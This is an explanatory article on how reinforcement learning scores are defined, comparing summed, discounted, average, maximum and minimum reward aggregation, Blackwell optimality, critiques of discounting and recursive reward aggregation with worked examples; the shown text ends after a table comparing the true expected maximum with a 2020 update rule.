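# How reward aggregation, utility functions and environment assumptions define a reinforcement learning task

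## What must be specified before rewards become a score?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that rates what just happened. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of the field's test environments, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) credit the method with mastering Go and StarCraft II, solving hard problems in robot control and optimising large industrial operations.

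To judge a reinforcement learning program, researchers must turn the rewards it receives into a score. Rewards arrive at different times, so researchers need a rule for combining them. Chance affects the rewards, so they also need a rule for weighing lucky outcomes against unlucky ones. Training results vary too, and researchers usually train a program several times and in several environments, then summarise the results. Researchers often make these choices by convention, although a different choice can reverse the ranking of two programs.

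### Agent, environment and state

The usual vocabulary is that of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

At each time step, the agent observes whether the robot's battery charge is high or low. It then chooses an action: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, if the charge is low, return to base and recharge. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue the robot. Searching brings in more cans on average than waiting but can drain the battery, with probabilities that depend on two constants, α and β.

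| Charge now | Action | Charge next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | average cans from searching |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | average cans from searching |
| low | search | low | β | average cans from searching |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 1 − β | −3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | average cans from waiting |
| low | wait | low | 1 | average cans from waiting |
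| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A robot's arm, wheels and battery are part of the environment rather than the agent, because anything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment. The reward calculation also lies outside the agent because it defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it would effectively have no task.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. Under the policy "search when high, recharge when low", the battery never runs flat. "Always search" is riskier. A trajectory is one complete run, with its observations, actions and rewards. Four steps of always searching might bring two cans, then one can, then a flat battery, then two cans after the rescue, giving rewards of 2, 1, −3 and 2. The same policy could produce different rewards on another day. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023)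 write the probability of a whole history as a product over its steps. The factor for each step is the chance that the environment produces the observation, multiplied by the chance that the policy picks the action. The policy and environment together therefore determine how likely each trajectory is.

The robot's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. With S for the state, A for the action and R for the reward, a single function describes the whole environment:

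p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr(Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a)

For every state s and action a, the formula gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, and for each pair of s and a these probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend on nothing earlier than s and a. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The robot's gauge meets this restriction only if β is constant. If a battery that has been low for three searches fails more often than one that has just become low, "low" omits relevant history, and the designer must add the number of searches since the battery became low to the state.

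A state of this kind is partly the designer's choice. In the lecture notes *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Roy (2024) defines an environment as a set of actions, a set of observations, and the probability of each next observation given the full history and the latest action. The same office seen through a colour camera and through a monochrome one is two environments, because the observations differ. The definition does not mention states. The designer then chooses a summary of the history to serve as the state. The complete history always has the Markov property, but it grows with every step.

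### Combining the rewards of one trajectory

An aggregation rule is a function that turns the rewards of one trajectory into one number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows many such rules, since it introduces the return as "some specific function of the reward sequence" before using a sum. "Return" usually means that sum, with or without a discount, so "aggregation rule" is the broader term.

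The table compares three trajectories from the same environment. X has four rewards of 3. Y has no reward for three steps and then a reward of 10. Z has rewards of 5 and 4 and then ends. In the last column, a reward's weight is halved for each step of delay, so X is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375.

| Trajectory | Rewards | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Discounted sum, factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
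| X | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.625 |
| Y | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Z | 5, 4, end | 9 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

X comes first by the sum and Y by the maximum. Z comes last by the sum, but first by the mean, the minimum and the discounted sum. The winner changes even though the rewards stay the same, and each rule suits some purpose. An office manager who wants as many cans as possible will add them up. A chemist who screens compounds for a drug may care only about the best one found. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives drug screening as a case for the maximum.

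Z has the highest mean when its trajectory is taken to end after two steps. Textbooks often use one notation for tasks that end and tasks that run on, by letting a finished trajectory continue forever in an absorbing state, which has no exit and gives a reward of 0 at every step. Extending Z to four steps this way gives the rewards 5, 4, 0, 0. Its sum is still 9 and its discounted sum is still 7, but its mean falls to 2.25, below both X and Y, and its minimum falls to 0, so X now has the highest mean and the highest minimum. Anyone who reports a mean or a minimum must therefore also say where the trajectory stops. Tang and colleagues avoid the added zeros by splitting the calculation into two functions. The first generates the list of rewards from a starting state, a policy and an environment, and halts when the trajectory does. The second takes the list and returns a number, and it can be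 replaced without changing the first.

An aggregation rule can also be the training objective. Tang and colleagues trained agents to walk from one corner of a three-by-four grid to the opposite corner, with a small penalty for each step and a positive reward at the goal. The rewards were the same throughout. The agent that maximised the discounted maximum became indifferent to the penalties along the way and took a short path, while the discounted minimum produced cautious behaviour. This toy example shows that the rule can change what an agent learns to do as well as how it is scored afterwards.

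### Averaging over chance

Each trajectory is a single draw from those a policy might produce, so the policy's score must cover all of them. The usual choice is the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Van Roy points out that this average accounts for the designer's ignorance of how the environment works, the randomness that would remain even with full knowledge of it, and any random choices in the agent's algorithm.

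A policy can be scored by something other than its expected return. Suppose one policy always earns a return of 12, and another earns either 30 or 0 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected return, 15, but an evaluator who looks at the worst case will choose the first. A utility function, which transforms each return before averaging, can express attitudes to risk between those of the worst-case evaluator and one who uses the expected return. The expected value also describes an average over many trajectories, whereas a deployed agent follows only one. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) informally call a reward process ergodic when the average along one endless trajectory matches the average over many.

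When the aggregation rule is not a sum, it matters whether one aggregates the rewards before or after taking the expectation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the rewards over two steps are 10 then 0, or 0 then 10. The maximum is 10 in either case, so the expected maximum is 10. If one averages first, each step has an expected reward of 5, so the maximum is 5. With a sum, both orders give 10, which is why the distinction rarely comes up in ordinary reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximising the largest reward, from 2006, swapped the two operations and so optimised the wrong quantity.

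### Combining training runs and environments

So far the policy has been fixed, but researchers mostly want to compare learning algorithms, and an algorithm trained twice with different random numbers produces two different policies. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure the spread over repeated trials of one trained policy separately from the spread over training runs. They compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari video games. In both groups, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

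Scores can vary widely between training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained identically configured agents 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed and scored around 0. The distribution had two peaks, and the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded the failures. Those failures matter more to a user who can train only once and must use the result than to one who can train ten times and keep the best policy.

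Even "the score of a run" has no fixed meaning. Tanaka and Mahmood average the returns of all episodes in the run, including the early ones. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, average the returns of 100 test episodes run after training. An algorithm that learns slowly but ends up performing very well scores high on the test episodes and low on the average over the whole run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, includes this choice in its opening list of decisions, along with how long to run the agent and whether to count episodes or steps.

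With all the parts in place, the score is a composition of functions:

Score = C(E(g(r₁, r₂, r₃, …)))

Here g is the rule for aggregating the rewards of one trajectory. E averages over chance, separately for each trained agent in each environment. An evaluator with a utility function u would replace E(g(…)) with E(u(g(…))). C combines the resulting numbers over all runs and environments.

Agarwal and colleagues' study of Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows only two to three hours of play per game, provides an example of g, E and C. The rule g adds up the rewards of an episode without discounting, and the mean over the 100 test episodes estimates E. A linear rescaling then sets random play to 0 and an average human to 1, because points in different games are not comparable. C takes the mean over runs for each game, then the median over the 26 games. The choice of C matters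 because a huge score in one game can dominate a mean over games, while a median can stay the same even if scores in nearly half the games drop to 0.

A change of evaluation protocol reversed the ranking of two algorithms, CURL and the older DER. Published results put CURL ahead, but its evaluation used a protocol similar to reporting the best score reached during training, whereas the usual practice is to report performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, its results were far above those reported for CURL. DER also strongly outperformed CURL in their own runs, which used the same protocol for both.

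### Why a reward signal does not yet define a task

An environment with a reward signal does not yet define a task. Two evaluators can watch the same agents and agree on every reward, but still disagree about which agent did better because they differ over g, the treatment of chance, or C.

Luo and colleagues split an MDP into an environment (states, actions and transition probabilities) and a task (a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and a horizon). The same maze can then be used for two tasks, such as finding the exit and patrolling the corridors. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) draws a similar line, and adds to the task the set of policies under consideration and a weight for how much each state matters. Both definitions put the discount in the task and the transition probabilities in the environment. Neither provides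 for a maximum, a utility function or a summary over runs, so a specification that is complete by either definition still leaves much of the score unstated. Bowling and colleagues start from the goal itself, which they define as a preference between probability distributions over histories, without reference to any environment. They then ask when rewards can express that preference, which is the question behind the "reward hypothesis".

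White shows that changing the discount alone can change an agent's behavior. In her simulation, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. It loses 1 point per step, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, and a little more for every turn. The turning penalty doubles while the passenger is aboard. The streets and rewards stay the same, and only the discount at the moment of pickup varies. When it is 0.1, later penalties still count a little, so the taxi approaches the passenger from a direction that saves turns afterwards and finishes with a total of −7.7. When it is 0, nothing after the pickup counts, so the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, has to turn more often later, and finishes with −8.

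In a further variant, White applied the zero discount to the state of being at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard, instead of to the act of picking up. The taxi collected its passenger and then shuttled back and forth around the platform without ever delivering anyone, because each return to the platform removed all later costs from the objective. This policy is optimal for the objective that produced it, but it is by far the worst of the three when measured by the plain sum of rewards.

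## Does it matter whether rewards are summed, discounted or averaged?

Most work in reinforcement learning scores a trajectory by one of three aggregation rules. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, they are:

- total reward over T steps: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T
- discounted return: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1
- average reward: the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T as T grows without end

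Summing, discounting and averaging rewards can rank policies differently even in a very small environment. Suppose an agent starts at a fork with two loops that return to it. Loop A takes one step and gives a reward of 1. Loop B takes four steps and gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 5. Policy A always takes loop A, and policy B always takes loop B. Policy A has an average reward of 1 per step and policy B has 1.25, so B is better in the long run. If rewards are summed over a fixed number of steps, the better policy depends on that number.

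| Steps | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Total for B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Ahead | B | tie | A | A | B | tie | A | B | tie | B |

The lead changes because loop B gives a reward only at the end of a lap. After 11 steps, policy B has finished two laps and earned nothing for the three steps it has taken in the next one. From step 12 on, it never falls behind policy A. A designer who sets the episode length at 11 instead of 12 changes which policy scores higher, probably without meaning to. An agent that could observe the time limit would beat both policies by taking loop B while at least four steps remain and loop A after that, which earns 13 in 11 steps.

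With no time limit, both policies' totals grow to infinity, so the plain sum cannot rank them. Bowling and colleagues instead compare running totals, and count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never lower. Policy B passes this test at step 12. They apply the test to a formula in which the discount may vary from one transition to the next, so the test covers total, discounted and average reward. It cannot rank every pair of policies. If one policy repeatedly earns 2, 0, 0, 2 and another repeatedly earns 0, 2, 2, 0, each keeps overtaking the other, and both have an average reward of 1.

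### The effective horizon

If rewards have a maximum size, discounting keeps the return finite, at no more than that maximum times 1/(1 − γ). This factor is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead still count. Loop A gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted return equals the effective horizon.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|
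| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 5 | 4.34 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 10.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 123.12 |

A has the higher discounted return when 1 + γ + γ² > 4γ³, which holds for discount factors below about 0.869. At that threshold, the effective horizon is 7.6 steps, less than two laps of loop B.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the horizon is 20 steps, but about 36% of the total weight still lies beyond step 20. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers to measure the delay after which half of the weight remains, which is 13.5 steps for the same discount factor. By either measure, a fixed discount factor determines how far ahead the agent looks, and whatever that distance is, some task requires looking further. For example, Hutter notes that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

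### How close to 1 is close enough?

Policy B is optimal at the fork for every discount factor above 0.869. This makes it Blackwell optimal, which means optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. A policy's discounted returns from each state solve a set of linear equations, so each return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such ratios is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Only policies that always choose the same action in the same state need to be compared, and a finite MDP has finitely many of them. Their returns therefore have a last crossing, after which the ranking no longer changes. The discount factors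 from 0 to 1 fall into a finite number of segments, two in the case of the fork, each with its own optimal policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026).

Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell optimal, because the average ignores rewards received in any finite stretch of time. Suppose two roads of equal length lead to the fork, and only one gives a reward of 100 along the way. Taking either road and then following policy B gives an average reward of 1.25, but a Blackwell-optimal policy must take the road with the reward.

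In principle, one can find a policy with the best average reward by solving a discounted problem with γ close enough to 1. Earlier reductions of this sort relied on strong assumptions about the environment, some of them computationally intractable to check. Grand-Clément and Petrik removed these assumptions. They proved that every finite MDP has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and they gave an upper bound on that threshold.

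The newest bounds come from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They assume whole-number rewards of size at most W, n states, and transition probabilities that are all fractions with the common denominator M. A discount factor is then close enough to 1 whenever

(1 − γ)/γ < 1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounded down. The fork has n = 4, W = 5, M = 1 and C = 10, so any discount factor above 200/201, about 0.995, is safe. That corresponds to a horizon of 201 steps where 7.6 would do. A guarantee that must hold for every environment of a given size will be loose for most of them.

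For some environments the bound is not very loose. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or accept a penalty for a chance to advance along a chain of states. Each advance succeeds with probability 1/M, a failure returns the agent to the start, and the last state gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With ten states, M = 10 and a penalty of 1 per attempt, an attempt to reach the last state succeeds once in a billion times. The agent should try only if the discount factor exceeds roughly 1 − 10⁻⁹. Under average reward it should always try, because it will eventually succeed and the earlier penalties, which total a billion in expectation, do not affect the long-run average. Few people would want that policy, which suggests that designers should not automatically aim for the limit of γ = 1.

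Without randomness, the requirement is milder. If the designer only wants the best average reward, a horizon proportional to W times n³ is enough. For 100 states and rewards up to 5, the formula gives about 3.3 million steps. Longer horizons also require more computation. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the number of iterations a standard method for known environments needs is roughly proportional to the horizon, while the computation needed by some methods that learn from experience grows with the cube of the horizon.

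### When average and discounted value agree in the limit

All of this assumes a finite MDP. Hutter asked what remains true for an arbitrary stream of bounded rewards, with no Markov property and no guarantee that mistakes can be undone. He kept the discount fixed and let the agent grow older. On one side is the average of the rewards from step 1 to step m, as m grows. On the other is the discounted value of everything from step k onwards, as k grows:

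V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …) / (γ_k + γ_{k+1} + …)

The weight γ_k of step k can follow any pattern that never increases and has a finite sum, such as the powers of a single discount factor. Hutter proved that if the limits of the discounted value and the average reward both exist, they are equal. If the weights could increase, the limits could differ. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the weights are zero on every step with reward 1, the discounted value is 0 and the average is 1/2.

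Whether the limits exist depends on how the horizon changes with age. Hutter measures the horizon at step k as the sum of the weights from step k onward, divided by the weight of step k. If this horizon grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does.

Ordinary discounting has a constant horizon, so only the second guarantee applies, and loop B shows how the first one fails. With γ = 0.5, the normalised discounted value cycles forever through 1/3, 2/3, 4/3 and 8/3 at the four points of the loop, even though the average reward exists. Hutter's example of the opposite failure has runs of ones and zeros that double in length, as in 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and so on. The average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, while a discount with a fast-growing horizon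 gives a limiting value of 1/2. Weights that fall like 1/k² are the boundary case, in which each limit exists exactly when the other does. An agent with these weights looks ahead about as many steps as it has already taken.

The choice of rule can still make a difference, because the theorem compares two measurements of the same reward stream and doesn't determine which stream an agent will choose. Under policy A, both limits exist and equal 1, as the theorem requires, yet an agent with γ = 0.5 chooses policy A and gives up the 1.25 it could have had.

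### The argument that discounting gives no ordering of policies

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, raise a more basic objection to discounting in continuing tasks. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and an objective that assigns a number to each. The usual definition of discounted optimality for a continuing task doesn't assign a single number to each policy. It calls a policy optimal if its discounted return is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. Two policies can each have the higher return in some states, in which case neither is better under this definition.

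This does no harm as long as the agent can store a separate choice for each state, because some policy is then best in all states at once. Large problems have too many states for that, so they require function approximation, in which a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, has to treat many states alike. Such a formula usually cannot represent the policy that is best in every state.

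For example, suppose the environment alternates between two states, x and y, whatever the agent does. In x, going left gives a reward of 4 and going right gives 0, while in y, left gives 0 and right gives 5. The network cannot distinguish x from y, so it must use the same action in both. With γ = 0.5, the discounted returns are as follows.

| Policy | Return from x | Return from y | Average reward |
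|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
| always right | 3.33 | 6.67 | 2.5 |

Left is better from x and right is better from y. Random mixtures do not help, because raising the probability of going right increases the return from y but lowers the return from x. No policy available to the network is therefore best in both states. Average reward does rank the policies, with "always right" first.

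The obvious repair is to weight the states and add up the results. Naik and colleagues consider several weightings. Using the state in which the agent starts gives too much importance, in their view, to the beginning of a life that never ends, since the agent may never see its starting state again. The alternative they find natural is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends in it. The discount then drops out:

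average reward = (1 − γ) × (discounted return, averaged over the states as the agent visits them)

This holds for every discount factor below 1, provided the policy settles into a stable long-run distribution over states. In the example, "always right" has a mean return of 5 over the two states, and half of that is 2.5. Likewise, the four values around loop B average 1.25. An objective built this way is equivalent to the average reward.

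Naik and colleagues warn against inferring from the identity that any algorithm that maximises discounted value also maximises average reward. Q-learning and similar algorithms choose, in each state, the action with the highest discounted return from that state. At the fork with γ = 0.5, the return is 2 for loop A and 0.67 for loop B, so they choose loop A. The comparison does not include the higher values further round loop B.

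Raising γ towards 1 does not solve the problem for them either. The critical discount factor depends on the environment's dynamics, which the agent does not know, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1. The bounds of Allamigeon and colleagues do not remove this objection, because using them requires knowing the size of the rewards and the denominators of the transition probabilities.

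### What can be said for discounting

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper overstates what the argument establishes. Discounting combined with fixed weights on the states gives every policy a score, so any two policies can be compared. If every run in the two-state example starts in x, "always left" wins by 5.33 to 3.33. Naik and colleagues grant that such an objective could be useful in some applications, but they regard it as an extension of the reinforcement learning framework and question whether the weights make sense for an agent that never restarts. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks a restricted, finite set of policies by a single discounted score and extends Blackwell optimality to that set. Its illustrative task has a fixed starting state and a finite horizon, so Naik and colleagues' objection has little force there.

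Starting states also matter when a task may stop at any moment. If a process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, the agent receives the t-th reward with probability γᵗ⁻¹. The expected total reward therefore equals the discounted return, and the run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. For a machine that may break down or a customer who may leave, the discount factor can be estimated from data. More generally, the right weight for each step is the probability that the run lasts that long. If the run is known to end at step T, the weights are 1 up to T and 0 afterwards, which gives the plain total.

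Grand-Clément and Petrik note that average reward can jump when the policy changes only slightly, which causes problems for methods that improve a policy in small steps. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays in a room, and leaving takes it permanently to a place with no reward. An agent that never leaves averages 1, but one that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step averages 0, as does one that leaves with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 100 for the agent that stays and about 91 for the agent that leaves with probability 0.001.

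Hutter adds that maximizing the total or average reward can make an agent put off acting forever. In his example, the agent earns nothing until it first presses a button, and a first press at step k gives a one-time reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent with a lifespan of m steps should therefore wait until step m, and in the limit of an infinite lifespan it never presses. An agent that plans over a sliding window has the same problem, because if it looks two steps ahead, pressing at the next step always looks better than pressing now. Under ordinary discounting, the agent keeps to its original plan, which for γ = 0.9 is to press at step 4.

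These points support discounting where the discount has a meaning, such as a risk of termination or a real preference for early rewards. Often it has no such meaning, and Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that in some applications γ is merely an artificial parameter used to stabilize learning or ensure that it converges. Naik and colleagues' criticism is strongest for a system meant to run indefinitely, such as a server or a heating system, when nobody can say why γ should be 0.99.

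### Average-reward methods in practice

An average-reward algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average reward and learns, for each state, how far the coming rewards will exceed or fall short of it. On loop B these relative values are −1.875 at the fork, then −0.625, 0.625 and 1.875. Naik and colleagues trace such methods back to 1993 and mention a 2001 variant of Q-learning with convergence guarantees. But they list learning from another policy's data among the open problems.

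A related technique, reward centering, keeps the discount but subtracts the estimated average reward from each reward. This removes a large constant that all the returns share. With γ = 0.999, for example, the discounted returns around loop B lie between 1,248.1 and 1,251.9, so the learner must find differences of one or two units on top of a constant 1,250. Adding 10 to every reward would raise all the returns by another 10,000 without changing which policy is best.

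*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested several well-known algorithms and found that all of them did poorly when the discount factor was large or when a constant was added to the rewards. Centering the rewards improved performance on many of the tasks, did not hurt it on the others, and made the algorithms insensitive to added constants. This supports Naik and colleagues' practical complaint about discount factors near 1, but it also shows that a discounted algorithm can be fixed rather than abandoned, although the critical discount factor is still unknown.

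Newer work extends the average-reward approach to current algorithms. In 2025, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues published an average-reward version of soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for robot control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) cites it alongside a method that learns the whole distribution of relative values. In theoretical work, *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) studies an agent that has only one run to learn from. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies environments where a policy can settle into separate sets of states, each with its own average reward, so a single average no longer describes the policy.

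Changing the objective does not remove every difficulty of continuing tasks. The same empirical study found that its algorithms performed significantly worse when the experimenter did not reset the agent to a starting position. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) examined this problem in a version of soft actor-critic similar to one that already used centering, and tried to recover the lost performance by improving exploration.

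## What changes when the score is a maximum, a minimum or a ratio of rewards?

Under a sum, a discounted sum or an average, many small rewards can make up for the lack of a large one. This doesn't suit tasks such as drug screening, where a hundred mediocre molecules are no substitute for an excellent one. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak et al., 2020) points out that earlier drug-design agents optimised either the total reward or the reward at the end of the episode. Such agents could pass over an excellent molecule that appeared midway through an episode.

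In other tasks, the score is the lowest reward. A route through a data network, for example, is only as fast as its slowest link. Suppose one route has links with rates of 8, 3 and 9, and another has three links with a rate of 5. The first has the higher sum, 20 against 15, but it carries data at a rate of 3, while the second carries it at 5. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (2020) trains agents on this kind of task and notes that the route's rate does not split easily into one reward per link.

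Investors often use a ratio such as the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain per period by the standard deviation of the gains and so penalises volatility. A fund that gains 1% and then 3% has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1%, for a ratio of 2. A fund that gains 8% and then loses 2% has a higher mean, 3%, but a ratio of 0.6.

Gottipati and colleagues compared the sum with the maximum in a grid of gold mines, where an agent has 11 steps. Each mine gives its reward once, and most other steps give a reward of −1. Walking along the bottom row earns a total of 27.5, and the largest single reward is 6. Climbing to the top row and following it earns 26.8, but one mine there gives 9. In ten runs of each algorithm, ordinary Q-learning always took the bottom row, while a version that maximises the largest reward always took the top row.

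In the drug-design simulator, switching to the maximum raised the best predicted scores against three HIV targets only slightly, from 7.89 to 7.97, from 7.55 to 7.67 and from 9.05 to 9.20. Every method, including random search, reached 0.948 on a measure of drug-likeness. The results were also sensitive to the discount factor, and its best value differed between rewards.

### Computing a score one reward at a time

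Recursive reward aggregation, the method of Tang and colleagues, handles all these scores in the same way. It works backwards from the last reward, updating a statistic, which is one or more numbers that store the information needed to compute the score. The designer specifies the statistic's initial value, an update that combines each reward with the statistic of the rewards after it, and a final function that turns the finished statistic into a score. The last column of the table gives the score for the rewards 2, 6, 4.

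| Rule | Initial value | Update for reward r | Final function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s = 0 | s becomes r + s | s | 12 |
| Maximum | m = −∞ | m becomes the larger of r and m | m | 6 |
| Mean | n = 0, s = 0 | n becomes n + 1, s becomes r + s | s/n | 4 |
| Variance | n = 0, s = 0, q = 0 | as for the mean, and q becomes r² + q | q/n − (s/n)² | 2.67 |

Computing the mean requires two numbers, the length n and the sum s. If the agent knows only that the last two rewards average 5, it can't tell how much weight to give the 2 that came before them. Working back from the last reward, the statistic (n, s) goes from (0, 0) to (1, 4), (2, 10) and (3, 12), and the final function gives 12/3 = 4. The variance also requires the sum of the squares, which here is 56, so the score is 56/3 − 16. The Sharpe ratio uses the same three numbers with a different final function, the mean divided by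 the square root of the variance.

For a discounted sum, the update is r + γs, and for a discounted maximum, it is the larger of r and γm. The minimum works like the maximum but starts from +∞. Some scores do not fit the scheme. Tang and colleagues exclude the median, for example, because an agent would have to store an ever-longer list of rewards to find it.

### The generalised Bellman equation

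Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the value of the next state. For the discounted sum in a deterministic environment, the equation is v(s) = r + γv(s′), where r is the reward received in state s and s′ is the next state.

The same argument works for any recursive rule. Write τ(s) for the statistic of all rewards from s onwards, L′ for the list of rewards from s′ onwards, and ▷ for the update. Then

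τ(s) = statistic of (r, L′) = r ▷ (statistic of L′) = r ▷ τ(s′)

The first step splits the list into its first reward and the rest, the second applies the definition of the update, and the third uses the definition of τ at s′. In a terminal state the list is empty, so τ has its initial value. The value of a state is the final function applied to τ(s). If ▷ is discounted addition, the result is the ordinary Bellman equation.

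An algorithm can start with guesses for τ and repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side. This is only reliable if the equation has a single solution. Tang and colleagues prove that it does when the update is contractive, which means that it brings any two statistics a and b closer together by at least a fixed factor k below 1:

distance(r ▷ a, r ▷ b) ≤ k · distance(a, b), for every reward r

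To see why, suppose there were two solutions, and let D be the largest distance between them in any state. Both satisfy the equation, so D can be no larger than kD, and D must be 0. The two solutions are therefore the same, provided the distance is zero only between identical statistics.

The discounted sum and the discounted maximum pass this test with k = γ, but the undiscounted maximum fails it. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 3 at each step. The equation is then τ = max(3, τ), which every number from 3 upwards solves, so an agent that starts with a guess of 50 will never correct it. With γ = 0.9 the equation becomes τ = max(3, 0.9τ), and only 3 solves it. The mean, in the form given in the table, also fails, because adding the same reward to two pairs of length and sum leaves them equally far apart. Failing the test does no harm when every trajectory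 ends, because the values can then be computed backwards from the end.

Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as any other from every state. When the score is the mean reward, there may be no such policy. Suppose an agent receives 10 and must then choose between one further reward of 1 and three further rewards of 2. Counting only the rewards after the choice, the three rewards have the higher mean (2 against 1), but over the whole trajectory the single reward gives the higher mean (5.5 against 4). An agent that knows only its present state cannot tell that it has already received the 10.

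### Why the order of expectation and maximum matters

When rewards are random, the maximum or minimum of their expected values can differ from the expected maximum or minimum. Suppose an agent receives two independent rewards, each 0 or 10 with equal odds. Each has an expected value of 5, so the maximum and minimum of the expectations are both 5. But three of the four equally likely outcomes contain a 10, so the expected maximum is 7.5. Only one outcome has two 10s, so the expected minimum is 2.5, and using 5 instead would make a risky policy look safer than it is.

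Tang and colleagues argue that both quantities are legitimate objectives. In this example, an agent can expect 5 if it must choose which of the two rewards to keep before seeing them, and 7.5 if it can keep the better one after seeing both, as in a drug search.

The 2006 method that swapped expectation and maximum came from Kian Hong Quah and Chai Quek. Gottipati and colleagues corrected the swap in 2020 but, according to Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, did not remove the problem. The 2020 rule is

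Q(s, a) = E[max(r, γQ(s′, a′))]

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and a′ is the next action. The first maximum is now inside the expectation, as it should be. But Q(s′, a′) is itself an expectation, so the rule still averages over later rewards before comparing them with r.

For the two independent rewards, the rule happens to give the correct value of 7.5. It fails when the first reward lies between the possible later ones, as in an undiscounted example from Veviurko and colleagues. In that example, both policies first receive a reward of 6, then one of two possible rewards, each with probability one half.

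| Policy | Second reward | True expected maximum | Value under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 12 or 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Play safe | 9 or 7 | 8 | 8 |

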